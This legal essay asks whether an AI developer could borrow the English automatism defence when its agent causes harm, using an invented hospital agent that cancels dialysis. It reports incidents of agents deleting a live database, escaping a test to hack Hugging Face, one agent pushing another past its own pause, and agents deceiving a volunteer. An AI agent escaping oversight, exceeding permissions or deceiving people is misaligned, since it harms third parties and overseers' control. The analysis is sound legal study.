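# Whether an AI developer could plead an automatism-style defence when its system escapes its control

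## The automatism defence and how a developer might borrow it

Automatism is a criminal defence in which defendants accept that their body did what the prosecution alleges, but deny that their mind had any control over it at the time. A driver can plead it if a flying stone knocks them unconscious and their car then hits a cyclist. If the plea succeeds, the driver receives an ordinary acquittal, however serious the cyclist's injury.

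A developer (the company or person that trains or builds an AI system and makes it available) might want a similar defence if it were prosecuted because a system already in use did harm that nobody intended or foresaw. Its lawyers might then make an automatism-style plea, arguing that the developer lost control of the system much as the unconscious driver lost control of the car, and that the same excuse should apply. English judges developed the automatism defence case by case, for people who lost control of their own bodies, and Parliament has never put it into a statute. Whether it can extend to a company and its software depends on what the defence requires and why courts allow it.

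### The voluntary act requirement

For most crimes, the prosecution must show that the defendant did the forbidden thing and did it with a fault element, meaning the state of mind or degree of carelessness that the offence requires, such as intention or recklessness. Strict-liability offences drop the fault element, at least in part, so a defendant can be guilty of one without meaning any harm.

Criminal liability requires conduct that the defendant's mind controlled, or a failure to act when there was a duty to act. Lawyers call this the voluntary act requirement. The usual authority is *Bratty v Attorney General of Northern Ireland* (1961), a murder appeal to the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court. Lord Denning said that a voluntary act was essential "not only in a murder case, but also in every criminal case". His example was dangerous driving, which judges of the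 time treated as an absolute prohibition. A driver could not escape conviction by saying, however truthfully, that he had not meant to drive dangerously, but he could by showing that he was unconscious at the wheel. Lord Morris likewise said that a sleepwalker's violent act "could not really be considered to be the act of the person".

Academics still disagree about which element of an offence automatism denies. The Law Commission's *Insanity and Automatism* (2012), a scoping paper from the statutory body that reviews the law of England and Wales, explains why this matters. If automatism denies only the fault element, it is no defence to a strict-liability charge, which has no such element. The Lord Chancellor's speech in *Bratty* left open whether a jury in doubt about automatism would be doubting the defendant's state of mind or the act itself. The Commission preferred to see the plea as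 a denial of responsibility. It drew on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who wrote that these cases lack "a vital link between mind and body" and that nobody should bear criminal responsibility for them, however strict the offence. The paper's supplement quotes the criminal lawyer Andrew Ashworth, who similarly describes the plea as "a denial of authorship", meaning that the event is something that happened to the defendant.

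Lord Denning's driving example is hard to reconcile with the narrower reading, and the Commission describes the defence as available for all crimes, so the wider reading is the safer guide to English law. The wider reading also makes automatism attractive to a corporate developer, because proof that it did not act would defeat a strict-liability charge even where proof that it took care might not.

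### What counts as automatism

Lord Denning defined automatism as either an act "done by the muscles without any control by the mind", such as a spasm or a reflex, or an act by someone who is not conscious of what he or she is doing, for instance after a concussion. Other judges have worded it differently. The Law Commission collected four definitions from the case law and found that they all involved a lack of awareness or a lack of control, but it was surprised that a complete defence to any crime had no agreed definition.

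The best-known illustration is a driver who briefly loses control of the car when a swarm of bees attacks him. Mr Justice Humphreys offered it in *Kay v Butterworth* (1945), and it passed into *Hill v Baxter* (1958) and then into the textbooks. The driver is fully conscious but has lost control of his arms. A developer would need this version of the defence, since nobody at the company was unconscious when its system did the harm.

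The driver in *Kay v Butterworth* had fallen asleep, and the High Court held that the magistrates should have convicted him. The driver in *Hill v Baxter* said that an unidentified illness had overcome him. He lost for lack of evidence, although the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Goddard, accepted the principle. Lord Goddard said that a man who has a stroke might sit in the driver's seat "even with his hands on the wheel" and still not be driving. George Bratty's appeal also failed. In all three cases, the judges who gave the defence its standard statements ruled against the person who relied on it. Nobody knows how often the defence succeeds, and the Law Commission found no data on its use.

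### The limits of the defence

The defence requires a complete loss of control. In a ruling on motorway driving, the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Taylor, said that "impaired, reduced or partial control is not enough". The recent decisions requiring complete loss all concern road traffic, but the Law Commission considers that the rule applies to every kind of offence.

The cause of the automatism also matters. An external cause, such as a blow to the head, leads to "sane" automatism and a plain acquittal. An internal cause, meaning a malfunction of the defendant's own body, leads to the insanity defence if it amounts to a "disease of the mind" under the test that judges laid down in *M'Naghten's Case* in 1843. If that defence succeeds, the verdict is not guilty by reason of insanity, and the Crown Court can then discharge the defendant, order supervision or order detention in a hospital.

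Bratty's case depended on this distinction. He had strangled an eighteen-year-old woman, and he told police that "a sort of a blackness" had come over him. The only cause his doctors could suggest was psychomotor epilepsy, which everyone agreed was a disease of the mind. The trial judge therefore let the jury consider insanity but not automatism. The jury rejected insanity, and the House of Lords held that the judge had been right, because there was no evidence of any other cause.

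Mr Justice Devlin gave the reason for the distinction in *Hill v Baxter*. If someone loses consciousness by accident, it is reasonable to hope that it will not happen again, and safe to let that person go. If the cause is a disease, it may happen again, so the court needs some power to protect the public. The policy is sensible enough, but the distinction serves it badly, because whether a cause lies inside or outside the body is a poor guide to whether the danger will return. *Criminal Liability* (2013), the Law Commission's summary of its reform proposals for non-specialists, gives diabetes as the starkest example. A diabetic who misses an insulin dose through no fault of their own, and does something criminal in the resulting state, is treated as insane. One who takes insulin as prescribed and becomes an automaton is acquitted, because insulin comes from outside the body, as the Court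 of Appeal reasoned in *Regina v Quick*. The law also treats sleepwalkers and people with epilepsy as insane.

Courts have found psychological shocks even harder to classify. In *T*, a 1990 robbery case, the defence argued that a rape three days earlier had put the defendant into a dissociative state, without control over her actions. The judge treated the rape as an external cause, but had to distinguish *Rabey*, a Canadian case about a man who attacked a young woman after she rejected him. The court there had held that the "ordinary stresses and disappointments of life" could not count as external. Mr Justice Dickson dissented, objecting that sanity in law should not depend on how severe the shock was. The case law also has gaps. The Law Commission pointed out that a sudden attack of cramp is internal but not a disease of the mind, so it should logically lead to an acquittal, and that the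 law reports contain hardly any such cases.

The last limit is prior fault, meaning blameworthy conduct that helped bring about the loss of control. The defence failed for this reason in *Kay v Butterworth*, where a driver fell asleep at the wheel. He was not in control of the car while asleep, but according to *Common law defence of automatism*, an article for psychiatrists, he should have pulled over when he began to feel drowsy.

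### Where foreseeability comes in

Automatism excuses events because they were involuntary, but people often mistakenly treat unforeseeability as part of the excuse. That mistake would suit a developer, whose best evidence may well be that nobody could have predicted what its system did.

None of the judicial definitions mentions foresight, and in *Bratty v Attorney General of Northern Ireland* Lord Denning expressly rejected the idea that an act is involuntary "simply because it is unintentional or its consequences are unforeseen". Suppose a driver steers carefully round a parked van and hits a child whom nobody could have known was there. The collision was unforeseeable, so the driver may not have been careless, but automatism does not apply because he turned the wheel on purpose. Now suppose a man sees that a much larger man is about to shove him through a shop window and cannot avoid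 it. Although he foresees what will happen, his movement is not a voluntary act, since physically coerced movements are a standard example of involuntariness.

Foreseeability matters at a later stage, when a court asks about prior fault. Under a Court of Appeal formula quoted by the Law Commission, an incapacity will not excuse a defendant who could have "reasonably foreseen" it as the result of doing or failing to do something, such as skipping meals while taking insulin. This means that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have seen a real risk of that kind of event beforehand, though for some offences the courts ask instead whether the defendant personally saw the risk. The first question is therefore whether the defendant's mind controlled what happened, and the second is whether the defendant was to blame if it did not. A developer who proves only that the harm was unforeseeable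 has partly answered the second question but has not addressed the first.

### Who has to prove what

A defendant who pleads automatism must first put forward some evidence of it, and the judge decides whether that evidence is fit for a jury to consider. Mr Justice Devlin thought it would be quite unreasonable to make prosecutors show in every case that the accused was sober and not sleepwalking or in a trance.

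That evidence usually has to include medical testimony, and the defendant's own word is rarely enough. Lord Denning quoted an Australian judge's remark that a blackout is "one of the first refuges of a guilty conscience", and he wanted a plea of concussion to be supported by evidence of a severe blow shortly beforehand. Once the defendant has produced this evidence, the prosecution must make the jury sure that the defendant was not in a state of automatism. If the jury is left in real doubt, it must acquit.

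The rule for insanity is different. According to *A Practical Guide to Insane and Non-Insane Automatism in Criminal Law* (Nagesh, 2021), the defendant must prove insanity on the balance of probabilities, with evidence from at least two registered medical practitioners. A jury considering both defences must apply two burdens and two standards of proof. In *Roach*, a 2001 appeal, the defence psychiatrists had diagnosed "insane automatism of psychogenic type" in a man who they also said had no mental illness. The Court of Appeal held that the trial judge should have left both defences to the jury.

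These rules would appeal to a company. Once the company raised the plea with some credible evidence, the prosecution would have to disprove it to the criminal standard, even though the company would hold most of the records and expertise relevant to what its system did.

### An unfinished reform

Anyone who borrows from the law on automatism is relying on law that its official reviewers think is broken. *The defence of insanity*, the Law Commission's web page for its current project, calls the case law on both kinds of automatism "incoherent" and says it produces results that offend common sense.

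In its 2012 scoping paper, the Commission asked lawyers and doctors 76 questions about how the two defences worked, and it received 21 responses. Practitioners mostly agreed with the criticisms but said they worked around the technicalities. The Commission published provisional proposals in July 2013, then set the subject aside, saying that the rules on fitness to stand trial needed attention first.

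Daniella Waddoup, a research assistant at the Commission, explained the proposals in *Counsel*, a magazine for barristers. A new verdict, "not criminally responsible by reason of recognised medical condition", would replace the insanity verdict. It would cover physical as well as mental conditions, but only if the condition had wholly removed a capacity needed for criminal responsibility. Some diabetics who are now acquitted outright would receive the new verdict instead, and the court could then make orders to protect the public. The prosecution would carry the legal burden, though the defendant would have to produce two experts. Automatism would remain a defence only for people who lost control for non-medical reasons. It would still cover a driver who lost control because of a swarm of bees, so the part of the law that a developer would want to borrow would stay more or less the same.

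None of this has become law. In December 2024 the Law Commission's page for its *Insanity and Automatism* project still described the work as "paused for the moment". The *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform*, which reached Parliament in September 2025, listed the defence of insanity among ten new projects. As of late August 2026 the Law Commission had not begun that project and had published no documents or timetable for it. It planned to start "as soon as resources allow", using the 2013 paper as its starting point.

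### The developer's argument

At its strongest, the argument for an automatism-style plea takes the reason for the defence and applies it to a company that builds AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using software, accounts or machines with little supervision. The developer's lawyers could set the argument out like this:

1. Nobody is criminally responsible for conduct that his or her mind did not control. This holds even for strict-liability offences.
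2. A company has no body. It can act only through whatever carries out its decisions, which used to mean employees and machinery and now includes AI agents. For a company whose business is agents, an agent is the nearest thing it has to a limb.
3. The company's decisions reach the agent through training, instructions and limits on what the agent may do. These are the company's version of Hart's link between mind and body.
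4. Sometimes an agent acts outside everything that its developer intended and permitted. When that happens the link has failed, and the developer has lost control of the agent.
5. If the developer did nothing blameworthy beforehand to cause the failure, then the harm is something that happened to the developer. The developer did not do it.

The developer's lawyers could also appeal to fairness. The bee-stung driver's own hands turned the wheel into the pedestrian, and the courts would acquit him. The developer's staff may have been asleep in another country when the agent acted, and may have made no decision between its departure from its instructions and the injury. It would be odd, the lawyers could argue, to convict a company for what a machine did against its orders when the law acquits a man for what his own arm did.

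The developer argues that it did not act, which goes further than arguing that it acted without fault. The argument therefore depends mainly on the comparison between an agent and a limb, and does not require the agent to have a mind or anyone to blame the agent. Existing English authority gives little support for this comparison, because the definitions refer to a person's muscles, limbs and body.

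### An invented case: the hospital scheduling agent

Suppose a developer trains an AI agent to manage appointments and sells it to hospitals. An English hospital buys it and connects it to its booking system. The hospital is the deployer, meaning the organisation that puts an AI system to work in a particular setting.

One Friday evening a hospital manager tells the agent to clear the backlog of overdue outpatient appointments by the end of the weekend. The developer has configured the agent to change only the bookings a hospital assigns to it, and this hospital has assigned it only the outpatient clinics. That limit exists only as a written instruction, but the account the hospital set up for the agent can edit every booking on the system, including those of the dialysis unit, which cleans the blood of patients whose kidneys have failed.

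Over the weekend the agent cancels thirty dialysis appointments and reassigns the rooms and nurses to overdue outpatients. The dialysis patients get a text message saying that the hospital will contact them with a new date. One of them, who needs treatment three times a week, waits at home for the hospital to contact her and dies on Monday night.

Nobody at the developer or the hospital asked for, wanted or expected the cancellations. The developer had never seen the agent cancel a treatment session in testing before release. Staff at either organisation could have stopped the agent within seconds, but nobody was watching it. Even though someone could have switched the agent off, the developer had lost control of it in the sense that matters here, because it was acting outside what the developer intended and permitted.

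Suppose that prosecutors charge the developer over the death. Its lawyers argue that the company did not cancel those appointments, just as the driver attacked by bees did not drive into the pedestrian. Under the rules of proof, saying "the agent went out of control" would be no better as evidence than saying "I had a blackout". Before a judge would let a jury consider the plea, the developer would have to produce evidence of what the agent did that weekend and what led it to the dialysis list.

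## Establish what the AI system did

The hospital developer's lawyers have to describe the agent's conduct before they can argue that it was not their client's. The popular description is that the AI "went rogue". The phrase appears in the full headline of Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026). Fatimah (2026) used it in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* for agents that broke into another company's computers during a test. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* is about agents that their testers had deliberately put on the open internet.

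A criminal court would see these as three different situations, because a different party was running the agents in each. A customer ran the agent in the database case, the developer ran the agents that broke into another company, and a government institute ran the ones on the open internet. Calling all of them "rogue" hides those differences. It also presupposes that the system had broken away from its makers, which a developer making an automatism-style plea would have to show.

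In September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports his claim that when companies had said a system slipped out of human control, the audit trails later showed it following its instructions. This is one official's opinion, and no court ruling supports it. It is also too sweeping, because some agents have plainly broken written rules, but Ferguson was right to look at the audit trail first.

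For each incident, a court would want to know who granted the access the agent used, who could have stopped the agent, and how quickly. A company that could have stopped its system at any moment will struggle to show a complete loss of control.

### Five kinds of event

An AI agent can cause harm because it has a technical malfunction, pursues an assigned goal by forbidden means, is manipulated by an outsider, is misused by its user, or escapes during the developer's own testing.

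In a technical malfunction, part of the system fails and the agent's conduct no longer follows its instructions. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, reported that an agent called OpenClaw had started deleting her email inbox, although she had told it to confirm with her before acting. She had to switch off her computer to stop it. *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), an article from the British accountancy body ICAEW, gives her explanation that she had tested the agent on a dummy inbox, but the real one was so big that the agent lost the original instruction. A malfunction suits the plea better than most events because the link between the instruction and the conduct has failed, much as it does in a spasm. But Yue had given the agent access to her email herself, and she called the episode a "rookie mistake" on her part.

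Companies sometimes dispute that their AI failed. The *Financial Times* reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, disrupted one of the company's cloud services for 13 hours in December 2025 after an engineer let it work on a problem by itself. Amazon blamed "a misconfigured role", meaning incorrect permissions, and said that any developer tool could have caused the disruption. That explanation may reassure customers, but it would help a prosecutor, who would want to know who set the permissions.

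An agent can also work as built and still break its rules, by pursuing its assigned goal through forbidden steps. This makes the plea harder to argue because the conduct looks purposeful. The developer would have to argue that its instructions about the goal reached the agent but its instructions about the limits did not. That sounds like only a partial loss of control, which is not enough for the plea.

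Outsiders can manipulate an agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent will read. Suppose a stranger had planted a line in a patient's referral letter telling the hospital agent to cancel dialysis sessions. The developer could then compare itself to the man shoved through the shop window, with the stranger as the person who shoved him. The prosecution would ask why the developer had built an agent that took orders from a letter, but that question is about earlier fault.

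A developer hardly needs the plea when a user misuses the system. If the hospital manager had ordered the dialysis cancellations out of spite, the agent would have done what its user asked, and the developer would say that the manager committed the crime. The dispute would then be about what the developer knew. Ferguson took this view in 2024, when he dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate consumer reviews. He thought a provider was liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would use the product to break the law.

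An escape during the developer's own testing differs from the others mainly in its setting. The system may have malfunctioned or pursued its goal by forbidden means, but no hospital or customer is involved. The developer wrote the task, built the enclosure, chose which safeguards to leave off and could end the test. It would find the plea hard to argue because it has nobody else to blame. But a system that gets out through a flaw nobody knew about has escaped its developer's control more literally than an agent that misuses a customer's password.

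### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. On Friday 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a practice copy of the service. The agent encountered mismatched login credentials and responded by deleting the storage volume that held the live database at Railway, the company's cloud provider. Crane, the founder, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories and emails. By 27 April, Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according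 to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

The agent had found an access token, which works like a password, in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, and Crane says he had no idea that it could also delete live data. He blames Railway for not offering tokens with narrower permissions. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens did exist but concedes that the process for creating one "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". On either account, people had created every permission that the agent used. Brinsa notes that the agent broke its written rules without exceeding its access.

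Crane was monitoring the agent, according to ICAEW, but could not act in time. Railway was better placed to prevent the loss. Its dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the route the agent used carried them out immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that route. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the loss.

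PocketOS seems a clear case of forbidden means, but the exact wording of the rules still matters. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data, it replied with what he calls a confession, which quoted a rule to "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asks. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a cloud storage volume is not a git command, so the rule did not literally cover what the agent did, although its purpose obviously did. Crane says his project also had its own safety rules, and a court would need to read those too.

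The confession is poor evidence. The model generated it after the event, in answer to a question that presupposed wrongdoing, and it does not record the process that led to the deletion. It may be accurate, but only the logs could confirm that.

A prosecutor would also have to choose a defendant. *Incident 1469* (2026), an entry in the public AI Incident Database, lists Anthropic, Cursor and Cursor's maker, Anysphere, as the alleged developers, and PocketOS as the deployer.

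### Agents under test in the summer of 2026

The best-documented cases of agents accessing systems they should have left alone come from tests, where the agents were not serving customers. These cases may be relevant to what later developers could foresee, but they also show how much the facts can differ between incidents with similar headlines.

The most serious incident began at OpenAI, which in May and June 2026 was training research models that it did not plan to release. Agents running on these models found ways to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another, neither of which OpenAI had permitted. In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, while looking for the answers to their test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran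 their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, on OpenAI's systems.

Nobody had granted the agents this access. They exploited security flaws, some previously unknown, so "escape" is a fair word for what happened. OpenAI could still have stopped them at any time, and it had several warning signs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet. Axios reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June and that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed within days. OpenAI began stopping the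 runs on 19 July, about seven weeks after the internal team first noticed the activity and three days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion.

OpenAI accepts that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". It also admits that it did not apply its usual monitoring of models' written reasoning to this evaluation, and that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. These admissions are credible because they run against the company's interest. OpenAI has since quarantined the main model involved and held back its largest training run. Staff who receive the most severe kind of alert must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

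In one episode, an OpenAI agent wrote in its reasoning that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, and it paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on. Because the second agent was also OpenAI's, the company could not blame outside manipulation.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them its Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, called it the second such disclosure by a major AI lab that month. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, had left a live internet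 connection, so the models reached these systems without breaking out of anything. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and for most of each run their reasoning treated the real companies as part of the exercise. In the worst incident, they took credentials and accessed several hundred rows of one company's data.

Anthropic or Irregular could have ended those runs at once if either had been watching. The earliest run dated from April. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day its review began, and told the organisations four days later. Two had noticed nothing, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its findings. The company judged the incidents closer to an "operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their makers want. A developer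 that gave the same explanation in court would be blaming its own arrangements more than its models.

The third case involved the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. Between 25 and 28 July, agents it was testing took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent created fake online identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code for a public software project. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that this was not an escape, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI also had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people. Staff shut everything down within an hour of an alert, but the behaviour had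 begun three days earlier.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 model accounted for 17 of those actions and an OpenAI model for the other two, but neither company ran the test. A developer charged over such actions would have a better argument than OpenAI would have in the Hugging Face case, because another organisation set the task, granted the access and could shut the system off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts the deliberate internet access at AISI with the accidental access in the company's own three cases.

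Other reports from the period give less detail. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) says that Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 breached an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test, and that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used an unintended internet connection to look up answers. *More agents go rogue* (Hof, 2026) says that in September a researcher linked a swarm of agents, at least two of them from OpenAI, to break-ins at a government agency and elsewhere. A court could do little with the September report until someone established who was running the agents and what they had asked for.

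### The records a court would need

OpenAI and Anthropic could reconstruct their incidents because they kept detailed transcripts. For the hospital case, a court would need at least the following.

| Record | What it would show | Who would probably hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the agent's actions | Which bookings it changed, when, and in what order | Developer and hospital |
| Instructions | The exact wording of the developer's limits, the hospital's settings and the manager's request | Developer and hospital |
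| Permissions | What the agent's account could do, and who set it up | Hospital |
| Model version and safeguards | Which model was running, with which filters and monitoring | Developer |
| Material the agent read | Whether an outsider had planted instructions | Developer and hospital |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether the limit featured in the steps leading to each cancellation | Developer |
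| Alerts and staff messages | Who knew something was wrong, and when | Developer and hospital |

An AI system's behaviour can depend heavily on both the model version and the set-up around it. Anthropic's three incidents involved three different models, and only the newest stopped after recognising that its target was real. OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it repeated its test with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT. An expert who reran the hospital agent with the wrong settings could therefore badly mislead the jury.

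An agent's written reasoning is useful but may not answer the main question. AISI had its agents' transcripts and still could not be certain when an agent had recognised in its reasoning that it was acting in the real world.

These records also have to be kept safe, and the company under suspicion holds many of them. Jungco, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, recommends logs that nobody can alter without detection. After the Hugging Face incident, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents. In an English automatism case, missing records would first make it harder for the developer to get the plea before a jury. If the developer succeeded, they would then make the prosecution's case harder to prove.

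### What happened at the hospital

Suppose the hospital's records survive. The log shows thirty dialysis cancellations, each followed by an appointment for an overdue outpatient in the freed room. An agent that had broken down would be unlikely to produce such an orderly sequence. The written limit stayed in the agent's instructions all weekend, so it had not dropped out as Yue's instruction did. Nothing the agent read contained planted text. The manager had asked only for a shorter outpatient backlog, and the hospital had bought the agent as a finished product.

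The remaining possibility is that the agent pursued an assigned goal by forbidden means, which makes the hospital case similar to PocketOS. In both cases, the customer had granted the access, and only written instructions limited its use. But PocketOS lost its data in nine seconds, whereas staff at the hospital or the developer had a weekend to stop the agent.

The developer cannot compare the cancellations to a spasm, because the agent was efficiently doing the job it was sold to do. The developer has to argue that the agent stopped acting for the company when it reached the dialysis list.

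## Identify whose act is on trial

The argument that the agent stopped acting for the company works only if the cancellations are the act on trial. A prosecutor has no reason to accept that they are. An AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can prosecute the agent, and a charge has to name something a human being or a company did. In the hospital case, the charge could be based on how the developer trained, tested or released the agent, or on its failure to supervise or withdraw the agent that weekend.

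People at the company made those decisions while awake and in full control of their bodies. Where the charge is a failure to do something, such as supervising the agent, meeting the voluntary act requirement depends only on whether the company had a duty to do it. Denying voluntariness therefore doesn't answer the charge, because the denial concerns what happened over the weekend, while the charge concerns decisions made in the months before it or a failure to act during it.

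In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compares AI developers to the owner of a tiger. He says an owner who leaves the cage unlocked is responsible for not locking it, even if he never meant the tiger to hurt anyone. Nelson is not sure that AI models are as dangerous as a tiger in an unlocked cage. But an owner charged with leaving the cage open gains nothing by proving that he could not control the tiger.

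Two American civil claims over the Hugging Face break-in illustrate the choice. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports a claim that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents", which OpenAI calls meritless. A claimant who argues this needs a legal rule that treats the agents' conduct as OpenAI's own. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from November 2026, concentrates on what OpenAI decided to do. It alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, deliberately left off safeguards and missed signs that the agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which helps the Attorney General because the case is about OpenAI's own decisions.

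*Human–Robot Interactions and Substantive Law* (Gless and Whalen-Bridge, 2024) considers whether merely exposing people to a self-learning robot might be criminally negligent. Treating this as a crime might be reasonable when such robots first come onto the market, but the chapter favours strict licensing and civil compensation in the long run. If a court took the same view, the hospital prosecutor would have to identify a fault in how this agent was built, tested or supervised.

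### Hallevy's three models

The best-known attempt to fit AI into criminal law is *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), by the Israeli law professor Gabriel Hallevy. It proposes three models of liability, and an automatism-style plea does little to help the developer under any of them.

Under the perpetration-via-another model, the AI system is an innocent agent, like a child whom an adult sends to steal. Kingston (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*, gives the example of an owner who orders a dog to attack someone. The law treats the owner as the attacker, and it could treat a programmer or user who directs an AI system to commit a crime the same way. The model fits someone who builds an agent to empty bank accounts, but not the hospital developer, who never directed the agent to cancel anybody's dialysis. The developer would therefore not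 need an automatism-style defence against liability under this model.

The natural-probable-consequence model is meant for systems that were built for a good purpose but then do something criminal. It borrows an American rule under which an accomplice who helps with one crime can be liable for another that naturally follows from it. Kingston points out that the accomplice must have known that some criminal scheme was under way, and the makers of a scheduling tool know of no such scheme. He concludes that the model probably cannot support offences that require knowledge, although it might support offences of negligence or strict liability. The model has even less support in English law, because the Supreme Court held in *R v Jogee* (2016) that an accomplice must intend to assist or encourage the crime, and that foreseeing it is only evidence of that intention. A prosecutor who can prove negligence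 would do better to charge the developer with its own negligence than to treat it as an accomplice.

Under Hallevy's direct liability model, the AI system itself is the offender. Kingston finds it fairly easy to say that a system performed an act but much harder to say that it had a guilty state of mind, so the model works best for strict-liability offences such as speeding. Hallevy also wondered whether a malfunctioning program could plead something like insanity, or one infected with a virus something like intoxication. The developer could not use those defences, because the program would be the defendant.

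In *Forms of Robot Liability*, Weigend rejects direct liability for today's machines because, he argues, they cannot make free decisions or connect a punishment with something they did wrong. He leaves open the possibility that later machines could.

In one line of cases, defendants have successfully blamed a computer. Kingston calls this the Trojan defence, after the malicious programs that hide on a victim's machine. A British teenager was accused of launching a denial-of-service attack, which floods a computer with traffic until it stops working. He said that a Trojan had launched the attack and then deleted itself, and this left the jury in doubt. In another British case, a computer holding indecent images of children also held eleven Trojans. Unlike these defendants, who blamed a stranger's program, the hospital developer wrote the program it wants to blame. The comparison would help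 the developer only if an outsider had hijacked the agent, and the records rule that out.

### What programmers control

In *Are Programmers in or out of Control*, Bo focuses on programmers, using self-driving cars and autonomous weapons as examples. She starts from the position that an AI system can supply neither the act nor the mental element of a crime, so the programmer must supply both. This is hard to establish because time and distance separate writing the code from somebody's death, and users, other companies and the system's own learning can intervene.

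Her solution is a test of "causal control". A programmer has it if he or she could understand and foresee the risk that led to the harm, and if guarding against that risk was part of the programmer's "functional obligations", meaning roughly the job. She sorts the risks of self-driving cars accordingly:

- A badly designed algorithm that fails to recognise a pedestrian could make its programmer criminally responsible.
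- Training data that somebody else labelled wrongly probably could not, because the programmer could not foresee the mistake.
- A dashboard that lulls the driver into inattention is arguably outside the programmer's job.
- For a hacking attack, the answer depends on whether the programmer could have foreseen it and should have protected the car against it.

"Control" in this sense has little to do with automatism. In Bo's account, a programmer's causal control begins with the programming and continues into the car's behaviour on the road, so the programmer can still have it while asleep at home when the car hits someone. A developer that cites her work to show that it had "lost control" at the time of the incident would be misreading it. The developer can use her work to argue about causation, on the grounds that this particular risk was unforeseeable or was somebody else's responsibility.

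That argument is also weaker for a company than for an individual. Bo divides up the work so that a single programmer does not answer for everybody's mistakes, which seems fair. But the company may employ the programmer, the person who checked the data and the person who designed the dashboard, in which case it has all of their obligations. The engineer who trained the hospital agent may have had no say in the decision to rely on a written limit, but somebody at the developer did. The developer's better point is that the hospital, as deployer, set up the account that could edit every booking.

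### Why a company fits automatism badly

Definitions of automatism refer to muscles and a mind, which a company does not have. Weigend describes a company as "a mere product of legal rules" which cannot physically act or form an intention. The law deals with this by attributing to the company what certain people did and knew.

Automatism can therefore reach a company only through one of those people. If a director has a sudden stroke while driving to a client and hits a cyclist, the director was not driving in Lord Goddard's sense, so there is no driving offence to attribute to the company. At the hospital developer, nobody whose conduct might count as the company's suffered anything similar.

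The English rules for attributing crimes to companies changed in 2026. For decades, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the dominant test was whether the offender was the company's "directing mind and will". Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since 29 June, makes a company guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within the "actual or apparent scope of their authority" (the Act, quoted by the law firm WFW). A 2023 statute had already applied a similar rule to economic crimes. Section 250 replaces that rule and, according to the law firm Willkie, extends to areas such as computer misuse and health and safety.

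Brightmine's *What is the impact of the Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that a senior manager is anyone with a significant role in deciding how the organisation's activities are managed, or in managing them. A prosecutor's attempt to treat an AI agent as a senior manager would fail, because section 250 requires the manager to commit an offence and software cannot commit one. This is true even if the agent does similar work to a manager, such as reorganising a hospital's clinics over a weekend.

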